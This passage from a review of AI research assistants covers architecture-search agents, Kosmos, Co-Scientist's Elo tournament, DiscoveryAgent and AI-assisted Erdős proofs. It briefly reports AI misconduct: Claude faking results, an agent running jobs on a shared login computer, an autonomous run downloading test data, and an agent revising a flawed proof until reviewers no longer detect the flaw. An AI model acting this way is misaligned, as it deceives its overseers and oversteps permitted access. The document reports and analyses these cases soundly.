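The agent also carried settings from one dataset to the next without rechecking them. Mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training images, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 but raised it on CIFAR-100. The agent retuned such settings only after the researchers told it to.

The brief for the last phase, on the much larger ImageNet collection, required bold structural ideas and listed five examples. The agent tried adaptations of all five, so Safdar and Saadeldin count the list as an intervention that shaped the research. The agent tested 18 ideas in this phase, and accuracy rose only from 77.65 to 77.91 per cent. Near the end, the agent repeatedly wrote in its notes that it should move to "a fundamentally different operator family", but on the next turn it would propose another small variation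 on its current design.

Safdar and Saadeldin attribute much of this caution to their own procedure. A rule that keeps a change only if it immediately improves accuracy favours small, safe steps and prevents the agent from combining two changes that fail separately but might work together. Some of the caution came from the agent itself, which retreated to small adjustments after a bold idea failed, even when the instructions allowed another attempt. With one run and one procedure, the researchers cannot measure how much each cause contributed.

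Their table of interventions has nine entries, from the initial brief to the decision to stop. They call the record complete and classify every entry as strategic, since the agent chose each experiment, wrote the code and interpreted the results. The paper describes further human work elsewhere. After the agent tried to run training on a shared login computer, the researchers wrote a script to block such attempts. They wrote another because the agent mistook queued jobs for running ones. During active phases they also spent one to two hours a day watching for failures and clearing them, which would total 70 to 140 hours if all ten weeks were active. A project with few listed interventions can still take a good deal of human attention, so a reader needs both figures to judge how autonomous it was.

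Schwartz examined each result, but here the accuracy score caught unhelpful changes automatically. People were still needed to recognise from the pattern of results when the agent was searching in the wrong place, which the score did not show.

### A data column that Kosmos overlooked

An AI system can also overlook part of the data it is given. In *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化*, an article about AI's changing role in research for the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, 张 (2026) describes a molecular geneticist at Stanford who gave Kosmos a dataset with 30 million rows. Kosmos at first missed a column that distinguished two kinds of DNA region. After she corrected it, the system found a previously unnoticed feature of cancer cells.

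An omission like this can hide a finding. Suppose some measurement is 10 per cent higher in cancer cells for one kind of region and 10 per cent lower for the other. If the two kinds are equally common and start from the same level, pooling them would show no difference. Every calculation in the report could be correct, and a reader who followed the citations to the code would notice the omission only if she knew that the column existed and that it mattered.

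Mitchener and colleagues describe Kosmos as a system that runs repeated cycles of data analysis, literature search and hypothesis generation. An oversight in the first cycle can affect the hypotheses it tests later, so early correction is valuable.

The newspaper's account is second-hand and only a sentence or two long. It does not state whether the geneticist had described the column in her request, so either the request was underspecified or Kosmos failed to use information it already had, a failure that researchers have since measured by examining agents' traces. The article also does not explain how she noticed. Someone who collected the data or works with similar data every day can more easily see that a column is missing from an analysis.

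### When the model's idea is better than its details

In Schwartz's project, Claude handled most of the routine algebra well but got the central formula wrong. The Gizmodo article *Claude's Solution to Decades-Long Math Mystery Is 'Essentially Correct,' Physicists Say* (Lee, 2026) describes another physics case in which nearly the opposite happened. Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi of La Sapienza University in Rome were stuck on a mathematical problem about jamming, in which a disordered system suddenly becomes rigid, and asked Claude for a solution. Its first proof contained many errors, but the approach looked promising, and the two physicists pursued it and found a surprisingly simple resolution.

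A reader who checked that proof line by line and rejected it at the first error would have been correct, but would have missed the useful idea in it. Parisi and Zamponi had worked on the problem long enough to recognize that idea. Here again, they needed knowledge that was not in the prompt and that the reply could not provide.

Schwartz's own later work moved in a similar direction. In *Claude-shaped science*, a second guest post for Anthropic, Schwartz (2026) describes how he stopped struggling with Claude over problems he had chosen and let it look for problems suited to its abilities. This led him to build BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations, and Claude found uses for such calculations in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. At first these connections were often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable, so Schwartz brought in specialists to steer the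 work towards questions that their fields cared about. He had needed expertise mainly to find errors in December 2025, but by October 2026 much of the need had shifted to deciding which correct results were worth having.

### Successes, failures and the number of attempts

Schwartz wanted to know whether any series of prompts could lead a model to a sound paper in his field. One success is enough to answer that question, provided that the paper is right. It does not show how likely another physicist, or Schwartz with another problem, would be to succeed. He picked a problem that suited the experiment and had the knowledge to rescue it. Near the end of his first account, he mentions that he has since tried some ambitious problems and that most of these attempts fail. He gives no number and describes none of them, although a description of five failures might help a researcher plan her own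 project more than a second success would.

Reports of this kind tend to leave out failures. A researcher whose project fails has no paper to explain and little reason to publish the prompts, and a company has little reason to feature the failure on its website. Anthropic published both of Schwartz's accounts. The first is candid about Claude's faults, including faked results, but the project it describes worked. Safdar and Saadeldin have no model of their own to promote, and they record their failures, with every rejected change in the log. But they report only one run of one agent, and they note that another run could easily have produced a different design.

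A challenge announced in advance removes part of the problem, because people can see if nobody meets it. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) describes one. Von Hippel, a science writer and former theoretical physicist, publicly challenged AI companies to do a calculation in his old field. It concerned a simplified relative of the theories that describe real particles. Physicists knew in principle how to do it, and the difficulty was the amount of computation, which grows steeply with the number of "loops", or levels of correction. Claude completed the nine-loop calculation about a month later. Anthropic published this account too, but von Hippel had chosen the task before anyone knew how it would turn out.

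Estimating how often models succeed requires a set of problems chosen in advance, with every result counted. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, assembled such a set with a colleague by asking other physicists for unpublished results, so that models could not have seen the answers in training. Each problem takes a leading specialist about a day. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that the best models solved about 60 per cent of the problems in preliminary results Raju presented in September 2026. When the full set was ready, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90 per cent.

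Schwartz's list of errors comes from a year-old model, and the newest models would probably make fewer of them on a similar calculation. But Raju's problems are easier to supervise because each is already formulated and has an answer that somebody knows, so a wrong solution is easy to recognise. Schwartz had no answer to compare with his central formula and had to work out for himself that it was wrong.

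## Trials of systems that refine and compare hypotheses over several rounds

Biologists usually have to wait for an experiment to learn whether a model's hypothesis is any good. Google's Co-Scientist writes many hypotheses for each request and uses a model to compare them before anyone tests them in the laboratory. Google first described the system in a preprint in February 2025. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, Nature, May 2026) gives a fuller account.

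### From a research goal to a ranked list

The scientist begins by writing a research goal, which can be a single sentence or a long document with hundreds of papers attached. Co-Scientist turns it into a plan that lists preferences, constraints and the criteria for judging hypotheses. By default, a hypothesis should fit the goal and be plausible, novel, testable and safe, but the scientist can change these criteria. They are worth reading because the system uses them in every later comparison, so a misreading of the goal at this stage would affect the whole run.

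A supervising program then assigns work to several agents. In the published trials, each agent was the model Gemini 2.0 with its own instructions and tools.

1. The generation agent searches the literature and writes the first hypotheses. One of its methods is to simulate a debate between experts.
2. The reflection agent reviews each hypothesis. A quick review discards obvious failures, and a longer one searches for earlier work. A still deeper check splits the hypothesis into assumptions and assesses each separately.
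3. The ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs and updates their ratings. It simulates a debate of several turns between the leading hypotheses and makes do with a single turn for the rest.
4. The evolution agent combines, simplifies or extends the leading hypotheses. It never overwrites them, so a rewritten version has to compete with the original.
5. The meta-review agent summarises recurring criticisms and the patterns behind wins and losses. The system adds this summary to the other agents' instructions for the next round.

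Another agent groups similar hypotheses, which helps the system remove duplicates and choose pairs to compare. Most of the computation goes into checking hypotheses against literature and data, according to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026). Searching the literature helps the reflection agent recognize ideas that aren't new. When Gottweis and colleagues gave it published ideas, it scored their novelty at 6.14 out of 10 without a search and 2.38 with one.

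During the run, the scientist can refine the goal, criticise a hypothesis in ordinary language, or enter her own hypothesis in the tournament. At the end, she gets a ranked list and an overview. In a project on leukaemia drugs, a clinician spent less than an hour on the initial prompt and about three hours choosing candidates from the output.

### How the tournament produces a rating

The ratings follow the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rank players. Every new hypothesis starts at 1,200. In the standard version of Elo, the expected score of hypothesis A against hypothesis B is

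*E*<sub>A</sub> = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>),

where *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub> are their ratings. After the match, A's new rating is

*R*<sub>A</sub> + *K*(*S*<sub>A</sub> − *E*<sub>A</sub>),

where *S*<sub>A</sub> is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets how far one match can move a rating.

Suppose A has a rating of 1,200 and B has 1,400. The difference divided by 400 is 0.5, and 10<sup>0.5</sup> is about 3.16. A's expected score is therefore 1/4.16, or 0.24, which means A should win about 24 per cent of such matches. With *K* at 32, a common value in chess, the match changes the ratings as follows.

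| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the match | 1,200 | 1,400 |
| If A wins | 1,224 | 1,376 |
| If B wins | 1,192 | 1,408 |

An upset moves the ratings about three times as far as the expected result, so a strong new hypothesis rises quickly. The ratings are only relative, however. A hypothesis rated 1,400 has done better than its rivals in the judging model's comparisons, but it and its rivals may all be wrong.

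Elo also assumes that hypotheses can be placed in a single order. A judge might prefer A to B because A is more novel, B to C because B is easier to test, and C to A because C is more plausible. No set of ratings can represent that cycle. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that Elo has such limitations but consider it a good proxy for relative rank.

### Ratings by models and by experts

Gottweis and colleagues ran Co-Scientist on 203 research goals and divided the hypotheses from each run into ten groups in order of appearance. Later groups had higher ratings, and ratings were still rising at the end. On 15 difficult biomedical goals, Co-Scientist eventually overtook the other models and the best guesses of the experts who set the goals.

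This is weaker evidence of better science than it may appear. Co-Scientist's own ranking agent judged these matches, and the agents that produced the later hypotheses had read summaries of what won earlier matches. Gottweis and colleagues point out that the system does not optimise the rating directly. But it keeps building on winners, so ratings should rise whether or not the judge rewards sound science.

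They measured how often the system's reviews scored a correct answer above an incorrect one on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. This gives a rough indication of how well the system recognises a correct answer. With literature search, the figure was 0.651, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The system used Gemini 2.0 Flash, so a current model would probably do better.

Human experts also judged the output on 11 of the 15 goals, without knowing which of four systems had produced each answer. Co-Scientist received the best average ratings, 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. Its average preference rank was 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. Random ordering would give 2.5, and chance could easily produce a difference of 0.14 over 11 goals. Gottweis and colleagues say that the evaluation is too small for reliable conclusions.

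### Tests in the laboratory

The leukaemia project looked for existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia. Oncologists picked five of 30 top-ranked candidates for tests on cell lines. Three reduced the cells' viability, and one of these, binimetinib, did so at a concentration as low as 2 nanomolar. An earlier clinical trial of binimetinib in this disease had found limited benefit in heavily treated patients. Co-Scientist suggested using it at the start of treatment instead, but tests on isolated cells cannot show whether that would work.

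The researchers then asked the system for drugs with no earlier preclinical evidence in this leukaemia and tested three. Two had limited effect. The third, KIRA6, halved the viability of one leukaemia line, KG-1a, at 10 nanomolar, while a non-leukaemic control line required 180. This 18-fold difference is promising because it could allow a dose that harms the cancer and spares other cells. But two of the other leukaemia lines required 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so the drug was less toxic to those lines than to the control cells.

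In a separate project on liver fibrosis, or scarring, experts chose three of the top-ranked hypotheses. Drugs aimed at two of the three proposed targets reduced fibrosis in small laboratory-grown liver tissues without killing cells. One of these drugs, vorinostat, is already approved in the United States to treat a type of cancer.

These experiments confirm that the system can suggest drugs with real effects on cells. They provide less evidence about the tournament, because the laboratories tested candidates that experts had picked from the top-ranked ones. To find out whether a higher rating means a better drug, laboratories would also have to test low-ranked candidates. The tasks were comparatively simple, too. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes the hypotheses in this paper and a companion one as largely straightforward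 claims that a particular drug will work for a particular condition.

### How much of the gene-transfer answer was already in print

Co-Scientist's best-known result concerns cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that carry virulence and antibiotic-resistance genes between bacteria. They form their own protein shells but need a tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, to get into a new cell. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had discovered how cf-PICIs spread to so many bacterial species but had not yet published the finding. They asked Co-Scientist to explain the spread. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages, which expands their host range. This matched the group's main finding.

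Gottweis and colleagues say that the system reached this independently, with only minimal background information. In March 2025, New Scientist disputed how new the idea was. It cited a 2023 paper by the same group, whose title stated that this family of elements "only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature". It also reported that Co-Scientist had received the paper. According to New Scientist, the group believed in 2023 that an element could take tails only from phages in the same cell, and later found that it could also use tails from outside.

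If that is right, the system started with the mechanism and extended it. The extension was still valuable, since the specialists had at first ruled it out, but it was a much smaller step than working out from scratch that the elements use phage tails. Penadés's group had also chosen a question they knew had a good answer, which a scientist with an open problem cannot do. One match doesn't show how often the top-ranked hypothesis would be right.

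### When the better proposal wins on its wording

A judge that compares two proposals can reward confident prose, familiar terms or ambitious promises as well as good science. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely to be true, but the judge picks the better-written one 76 per cent of the time. Their ratings will settle about 200 points apart, as if one were the stronger hypothesis. Running more matches only measures the judge's preference more precisely. If the system then builds on the winner and gives its agents the reasons it won, the next hypotheses may have more of whatever the judge favoured.

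Co-Scientist has some protection against this. Its reviews check claims against the literature, and its simulated debates reduce the effect of the order in which the judge sees two proposals. Still, the judge is a model that reads text. According to *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), studies have found that the quality of such judges varies a lot between tasks and has to be checked against human ratings. Model-written reviews also give more weight to technical validity and less to novelty than expert reviews do.

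Two studies from Stanford University suggest that human judges have a related problem. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language. Some wrote research ideas, and others reviewed ideas from people and from an AI agent without knowing which were which. The agent also ranked its ideas in a tournament. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) notes that the agent produced 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and entered the rest in a Swiss tournament, in which entries meet others with similar records. The reviewers found the AI ideas more novel and slightly less feasible than the experts' ideas.

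Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had people carry out the ideas. They randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 researchers, 24 from the AI agent and 19 from human experts. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and wrote short papers. They could change details such as datasets but not the proposed method. A new group of 58 reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, scored the results from 1 to 10.

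| | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

(Average score as a proposal → average score after the experiments.)

As proposals, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. Their scores then fell significantly more than those of the human ideas and finished lower on every measure. This final difference was not significant when Si and colleagues averaged the reviews of each idea and compared the 43 ideas, so the study establishes that the AI ideas lost their lead but not that the human ideas were better.

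Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the method would work, but reviewers of the papers could see whether it had, along with any missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and high computing costs. One AI proposal had impressed reviewers with its plan to have native speakers rate a model's answers. The researcher who carried it out used an automatic judge instead to save time and money, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human evaluation. In all, researchers replaced planned human evaluations in six AI ideas and no human ideas. Excluding these six did not change the main result.

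Proposal scores were also a poor guide to project results. The correlation between scores before and after the experiments was mostly weak, and for excitement about AI ideas it was moderately negative. This is a problem for anyone who plans to fund the highest-ranked proposals. The ideas were all prompting techniques from 2024, and the agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the size of the fall in scores may differ in biology or with current models. Newer models may well write better ideas, but people and models will still have to judge the proposals without seeing results.

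### Choosing the next hypothesis after seeing results

Si and colleagues suggest feeding the outcomes of experiments back into the search for ideas. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, November 2026) describes a computational research system of the same name that does this and lets a scientist choose the direction each time.

The work proceeds in rounds, each testing one hypothesis. A director agent breaks the hypothesis into queries and sends them one at a time to other agents, which write code, analyse data or search the literature. The number of queries per round is capped, usually at 10 or 25. At the end of the round, the system adds the findings to a running report. Another agent uses the report to propose several hypotheses for the next round, each with a justification and a test plan.

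The scientist can accept one of these, edit it, ask for revisions or replace it with her own. She can also add instructions for the whole round, such as avoiding causal language. Before deciding, she can question a separate audit agent about the code and records. After she decides, the next round runs without her involvement.

Unlike in a long chat, she commits to a direction only when she has something new to base it on. The report also includes the negative results, so a failed idea can inform the next choice.

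Queen and colleagues compared a steered and an autonomous run on a problem in protein biology. Replacing one amino acid in a protein can leave its function intact or destroy it. The agents received the measured effects of 555,501 such replacements from 217 sets of experiments (assays) and had to build a program that predicted the effects of replacements at other positions in the same proteins.

The measure was Spearman correlation, which compares the predicted order of the effects with the measured order. It is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The median over the 217 assays was 0.551 for the steered run's program and 0.531 for the autonomous run's. The steered run's program did better on 134 assays (62 per cent), and its average advantage was 0.038. The two programs ranked second and third among 113 prediction methods.

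A machine learning scientist with experience of proteins guided the steered run towards modelling the effects of mutations directly, and the resulting program learned from 98 features of each mutation. The autonomous run instead combined the scores of existing pretrained models. Its program remained more competitive on some kinds of assay, including those for proteins with many known relatives.

### What one scientist and one run can establish

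The difference between the two programs is statistically significant (*p* = 0.0006), but that figure applies to the assays. With only one steered run, it doesn't show that steering caused the difference. Similarly, if only one of two students has a tutor, a 217-question exam can show convincingly which student knows more, but not whether the tutor was the reason.

The steered run's advantage could have other causes. The autonomous run used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write and run its code, while the steered run used the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 for its first eight rounds and Sonnet for the rest. The steered run also had a larger query budget near the end. The difference in models may have mattered, because a simpler coding agent that Queen and colleagues tested for comparison reached a median of 0.505 with Sonnet and 0.530 with Opus. That gap is slightly larger than the one between the steered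 and autonomous runs, although the autonomous run and the two versions of the coding agent did not differ detectably from one another. For these reasons, Queen and colleagues do not attribute the advantage to steering alone.

Chance may also have played a part, as Safdar and Saadeldin noted of their single run. The researchers had to intervene in the autonomous run, restoring it to an earlier point after it downloaded test data.

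The comparison shows that a scientist could redirect the system's hypotheses and end up with an excellent predictor. The record also shows how the scientist's guidance changed the method. Estimating how much steering usually helps would require several scientists and repeated autonomous runs, all with the same models and budgets. Some of the scientists should know little about proteins, since bad guidance could make the result worse than no guidance.

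### A goal that changed over 16 rounds

Astronomers use a galaxy's redshift, the stretching of its light towards longer wavelengths, to estimate its distance. Measuring redshift exactly requires a spectrum, which takes scarce telescope time. For most galaxies, astronomers have only images and photometry, the total brightness in a few colour bands. Queen and colleagues describe a project in which an astronomer and DiscoveryAgent built a model to estimate redshift from these two kinds of data.

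The initial request was for a model that would identify nearby galaxies, those with a redshift below 0.03, and also predict each galaxy's redshift. These aims can conflict. Suppose two galaxies have redshifts of 0.02 and 0.04. A model that predicts 0.028 and 0.032 classifies both correctly, but its estimates are off by 40 and 20 per cent. Another model might predict 0.031 for a galaxy at 0.029, which is a very good estimate but puts the galaxy in the wrong category. The astronomer had to reframe the objective repeatedly in the early rounds, mainly to settle which aim should come first.

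The results also changed which questions were worth asking. After three rounds of preparation, DiscoveryAgent tried several advanced training methods, mostly without success. In the sixth round, a small network that used only five photometric features did surprisingly well, ranking a nearby galaxy above a distant one in 88.8 per cent of pairs. Early networks that added information from the images peaked at about 87 per cent and then got worse. The astronomer and the system spent the next rounds investigating why. In the ninth round, DiscoveryAgent introduced a design that combined photometry and images, and the astronomer moved from broad exploration to refining that design, interpreting failures and judging when to stop. By the end, the system had trained 190 versions.

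The team then changed the definition of "nearby" to a redshift below 0.05 and retrained the selected models for a final test on a separately constructed sample. The best model ranked 97.1 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 95.4 per cent for a model that used only images and 90.0 per cent for one that used only photometry. These figures cannot be compared with the 88.8 per cent from the sixth round, because both the cut-off and the sample had changed. A second model ranked 95.8 per cent of pairs correctly but had almost exactly the same typical error in redshift, so the choice between the two aims affected which model looked best.

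An economist began with a much vaguer request to the same system, DiscoveryAgent, asking it to find interesting patterns in United States survey data. Most of the goal took shape during the project, which ended up focusing on the cost of home insurance in Florida. The economist wanted a description and had to correct DiscoveryAgent between rounds because it kept drifting towards causal claims.

*Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes PaperClaw, a system that is much stricter about such changes. It fixes the main experiment, the measure and the target before it has any results. Each hypothesis also has its own criteria for success, and nobody may relax the threshold afterwards. This prevents an agent from redefining success to fit its results, which is a serious risk when it can try 190 versions. The drawback is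 that a surprise like the one in the sixth round can lead to new hypotheses but is not supposed to alter the main test.

A team can reduce this conflict by exploring freely on one set of data and testing the final choice on another. The astronomy project mostly did this, although about 27 per cent of the galaxies in its final test had also appeared in the data used during the search. The ranking of the models stayed the same when the researchers excluded those galaxies.

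### Where a person can step in

The systems differ in when a person can intervene and what that person can change. AlphaEvolve users mostly make their changes between runs.

| System | When a person can step in | What she can change |
|---|---|---|
| Kosmos | Before and after a run | The objective and the data |
| Co-Scientist | Before, during and after a run | The goal, the reviews, the pool of hypotheses and the final selection |
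| DiscoveryAgent | Between rounds | The next hypothesis, its test plan and general instructions |
| Deep Research | Between cycles, when the system pauses | The tasks, the data, the hypothesis or the objective |
| PaperClaw | At any stage | The field, the hypotheses and the draft, but not a success threshold after the results |

In *Rethinking the AI Scientist*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) present a system called Deep Research and object to long runs that leave researchers waiting for hours. Citing the 2025 description of Google's system, they write that users cannot steer it through conversation during a run. Gottweis and colleagues, however, say that scientists can refine the goal at any time. The two papers may describe different versions of Google's system.

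In its semi-autonomous mode, Deep Research runs for up to five cycles by default and decides after each one whether to pause. It should pause if findings contradict each other, the request has more than one meaning or the next steps lead in incompatible directions. These are sensible times to consult someone, but the system may not always recognise them. The agent that Emami and colleagues tested asked one question in ten projects. Weidener and colleagues benchmarked only their data-analysis agent and did not test the decision to pause.

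DiscoveryAgent avoids this dependence by stopping at fixed points. If the system misreads the astronomer's request at the start of a round limited to ten queries, she can find out when the round ends. In an uninterrupted run of 16 such rounds, the same mistake could affect up to 160 queries. With more frequent stops, she could catch it sooner but would have to spend more time checking, and she valued the autonomy between rounds because it reduced the fatigue of approving every step.

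When a researcher steps in also determines what evidence she has. A Co-Scientist user who steps in during a run reads proposals and a model's reviews of them, the kind of evidence that misled expert reviewers in the Stanford studies. The astronomer could change direction because the sixth round's scores showed that five simple measurements were outperforming the image networks.

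## Mathematics, where prose can be compared with machine-checked proof

In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof, even if a model wrote it, whereas an expert who reads a proposed drug target has to guess whether it will work. Mathematics is therefore a good place to ask how much the surrounding prose matters once everyone knows an argument is correct.

### What Lean certifies

A Lean file contains definitions, a statement and a proof. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. The check does not depend on who or what wrote the proof, or on how many failed attempts came before it.

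*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this check from semantic review, in which someone judges whether the formal statement preserves the intended mathematics. The kernel cannot check that, or whether a result is new or important.

Lean can accept a proof even when the formal statement doesn't match the claim in prose. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 5 equals 0. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that one quantity is never smaller than another, and a model formalises this as "the first minus the second is at least 0", with both as natural numbers. Lean will accept a one-line proof because the formal statement is true of any two natural numbers, even if the original claim is false. The possibility of such a mismatch also limits Dijkstra's case for formal notation.

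### Two versions of Erdős problem 124

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on the website Erdős Problems. Quanta Magazine noted in August 2026 that Erdős sometimes worded them ambiguously, so they test whether a solver interprets the question correctly as well as whether the answer is right.

Problem 124 starts with a set of number bases, such as 3, 4 and 7. For each base, consider the numbers whose digits in that base are all 0 or 1. In base 3 these are 0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10 and so on, the sums of distinct powers of 3. Erdős asked whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of such numbers, with at most one from each base. For example, 15 is 10 (from base 3) plus 5 (from base 4). He assumed that the sum of 1/(*d* − 1) over all the bases *d* is at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the sum is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

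In November 2025, Boris Alexeev gave Erdős problem 124 to Aristotle, Harmonic's theorem-proving system, which produced a proof in Lean within hours. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked on the Lean community's chat forum whether this was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on formalisation, replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems should first confirm that the formal statement was right.

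The proof turned out to be short. List the powers of all the bases in order of size, including a 1 for each base. If every power *x* in the list is at most one more than the sum of the powers before it, then every positive integer is a sum of distinct entries. For each base *d*, the powers smaller than *x* add up to at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1). Adding over all the bases gives at least

(*x* − 1) × Σ 1/(*d* − 1) ≥ *x* − 1,

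which is exactly what the argument needs.

The argument relies on the 1s, because without them the sum of the smaller powers can fall below *x* − 1. It therefore fails for a harder version that Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li posed in a 1996 paper. There, the number chosen for each base must be divisible by that base, or by a fixed higher power of it, which excludes the 1s. This version also requires that the bases have no common factor, since otherwise every sum would be a multiple of that factor.

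Bloom explained on the forum that Aristotle had solved the easier version, which Erdős had asked in two 1997 problem collections. He speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version and miswritten it. The proof was correct, and the Lean statement matched something Erdős had written, but people still had to read the old papers to find out which question the proof answered. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, part of a public library of formal conjectures, now has a separate statement for each version and credits Aristotle with solving only the easier one.

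### A forum decides what problem 728 means

Problem 124 had two clear versions, but the wording of problem 728 was vague. The problem is to find how large *a* + *b* − *n* can be if *a*! *b*! divides *n*! (*a* + *b* − *n*)!. Taken literally, it has trivial answers. If *a* equals *n*, the two products are identical and *a* + *b* − *n* equals *b*, which can be arbitrarily large. Requiring *a* and *b* to stay below a fixed fraction of *n* rules this out.

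*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) reports that on 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof that Aristotle had built from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. This proof settled one reading of the problem. Participants on the website's forum discussed what Erdős had probably intended and agreed that the proof was only a partial result. The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could handle the version they had identified. The answer was yes, and by 6 January Aristotle had produced a second formal proof, which the forum accepted as a full solution.

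Lean had certified the first proof as firmly as the second. A discussion in ordinary language determined which of them solved the problem.

### Correct answers to the wrong question

Google DeepMind tested its research agent Aletheia on the 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open in December 2025. Aletheia writes proofs in prose, and another part of the system checks them, also in prose. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report that 212 answers passed this check. Human mathematicians could grade 200 of them definitively:

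| Judgement | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but not for the intended problem | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |

About four in five of the correct answers therefore did not address the intended problem. The most common cause was a technical term with more than one valid meaning. Bloom's site states its conventions, but nobody had given them to Aletheia, and including them in the prompt might have prevented many of these failures. It would not have helped with problem 75, where the site had accurately copied Erdős's own flawed wording. Current models would no doubt solve more of the problems, but they would start from the same ambiguous statements.

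Prose proofs also left room for disagreement about what counts as a proof. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first solution to problem 1051. Four accepted a step that appealed to "standard comparison theorems", but the fifth considered it too loose, and they still disagreed after discussing it. A Lean proof would have had to spell out that step. But using Lean would not have exposed the 50 misreadings or helped with the longest part of the work, finding out whether the answers were already in print. That search helped reduce the number of apparently new solutions from nine to four.

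### A workspace for refining the question

The AI co-mathematician, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2026, starts with a conversation about what to prove, whereas AlphaEvolve needs an evaluator before it can start. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example based on the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest flat shape that can get round a corner in a corridor. A user uploads a paper and asks for upper bounds on the variants it discusses. The coordinating agent replies that the classic problem is already solved but two variants are open. It asks which variant the user wants to work on, and whether the aim is to prove that a known lower bound is optimal or to find any new upper bound. The user then edits a list of goals and must approve it before other agents begin, so the system, like DiscoveryAgent, stops for the user at a fixed point.

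After that, separate groups of agents search the literature, write code and attempt proofs. The user can message the coordinator at any time. Each group produces a working paper with margin notes that show, for example, that a shortcut came from the user or a number from a particular publication. Notes and highlighting also mark passages on which the writing and reviewing agents could not agree. If the reviewers never approve a paper, the user receives it with a prominent warning. Failed attempts stay in the project's files.

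This design helped Marc Lackenby, an early user who works in topology and group theory. He entered a question from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open problems in group theory. The question is whether one can describe every finite group by a finite list of relations such that dropping any one of them makes the group infinite. The system produced a proof, and a reviewing agent rejected it because it had a gap. Lackenby could still read the draft because the system doesn't display only approved proofs. He thought the strategy very clever and realised he knew how to fill the gap, and the answer to the question turned out to be yes.

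Another user, Gergely Bérczi, found a key idea through a margin note and asked the system about it. Semon Rezchikov obtained a lemma he needed. He also valued quickly finding out that another approach, which might have taken him a week, was a dead end. These are selected cases from a small group, and Zheng and colleagues say other users found the system less effective.

On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems with definite answers, the co-mathematician solved 23 of 48, or 48 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is based on, scored 19 per cent. The comparison is not quite even, because the co-mathematician had no limit on its computation. For this test, the developers removed the opening conversation and fixed the goal as "solve the problem", so the score does not measure how well the system helps users choose problems.

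The margin notes help readers decide what to check, but all the proofs are informal and the reviewers are models. Zheng and colleagues describe a relatively rare failure in which an agent cannot repair a flaw and keeps revising until the reviewers no longer detect it, so the user gets a wrong proof without a warning. The team also found that mathematicians tend to associate good typesetting, at which models excel, with rigour.

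### What readers received with recent proofs

AI systems have since proved much larger results. In May 2026, ChatGPT disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be one unit apart. Buzzard recalls in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), a post on the Xena blog, that the announcement came with testimonies from mathematicians who had checked the argument. He knew many of them and trusted a few. Most readers at first had to rely on those experts' reputations. About five weeks later, Alexeev announced that he had guided ChatGPT to a complete formalisation in Lean.

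In September, an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, by proving that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time, even when the motion starts out smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) links to a written account and a Lean proof. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the company's figures: the agents took about 88 hours to find the proof, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to formalise and verify it. The agents exchanged about 2.7 million messages.

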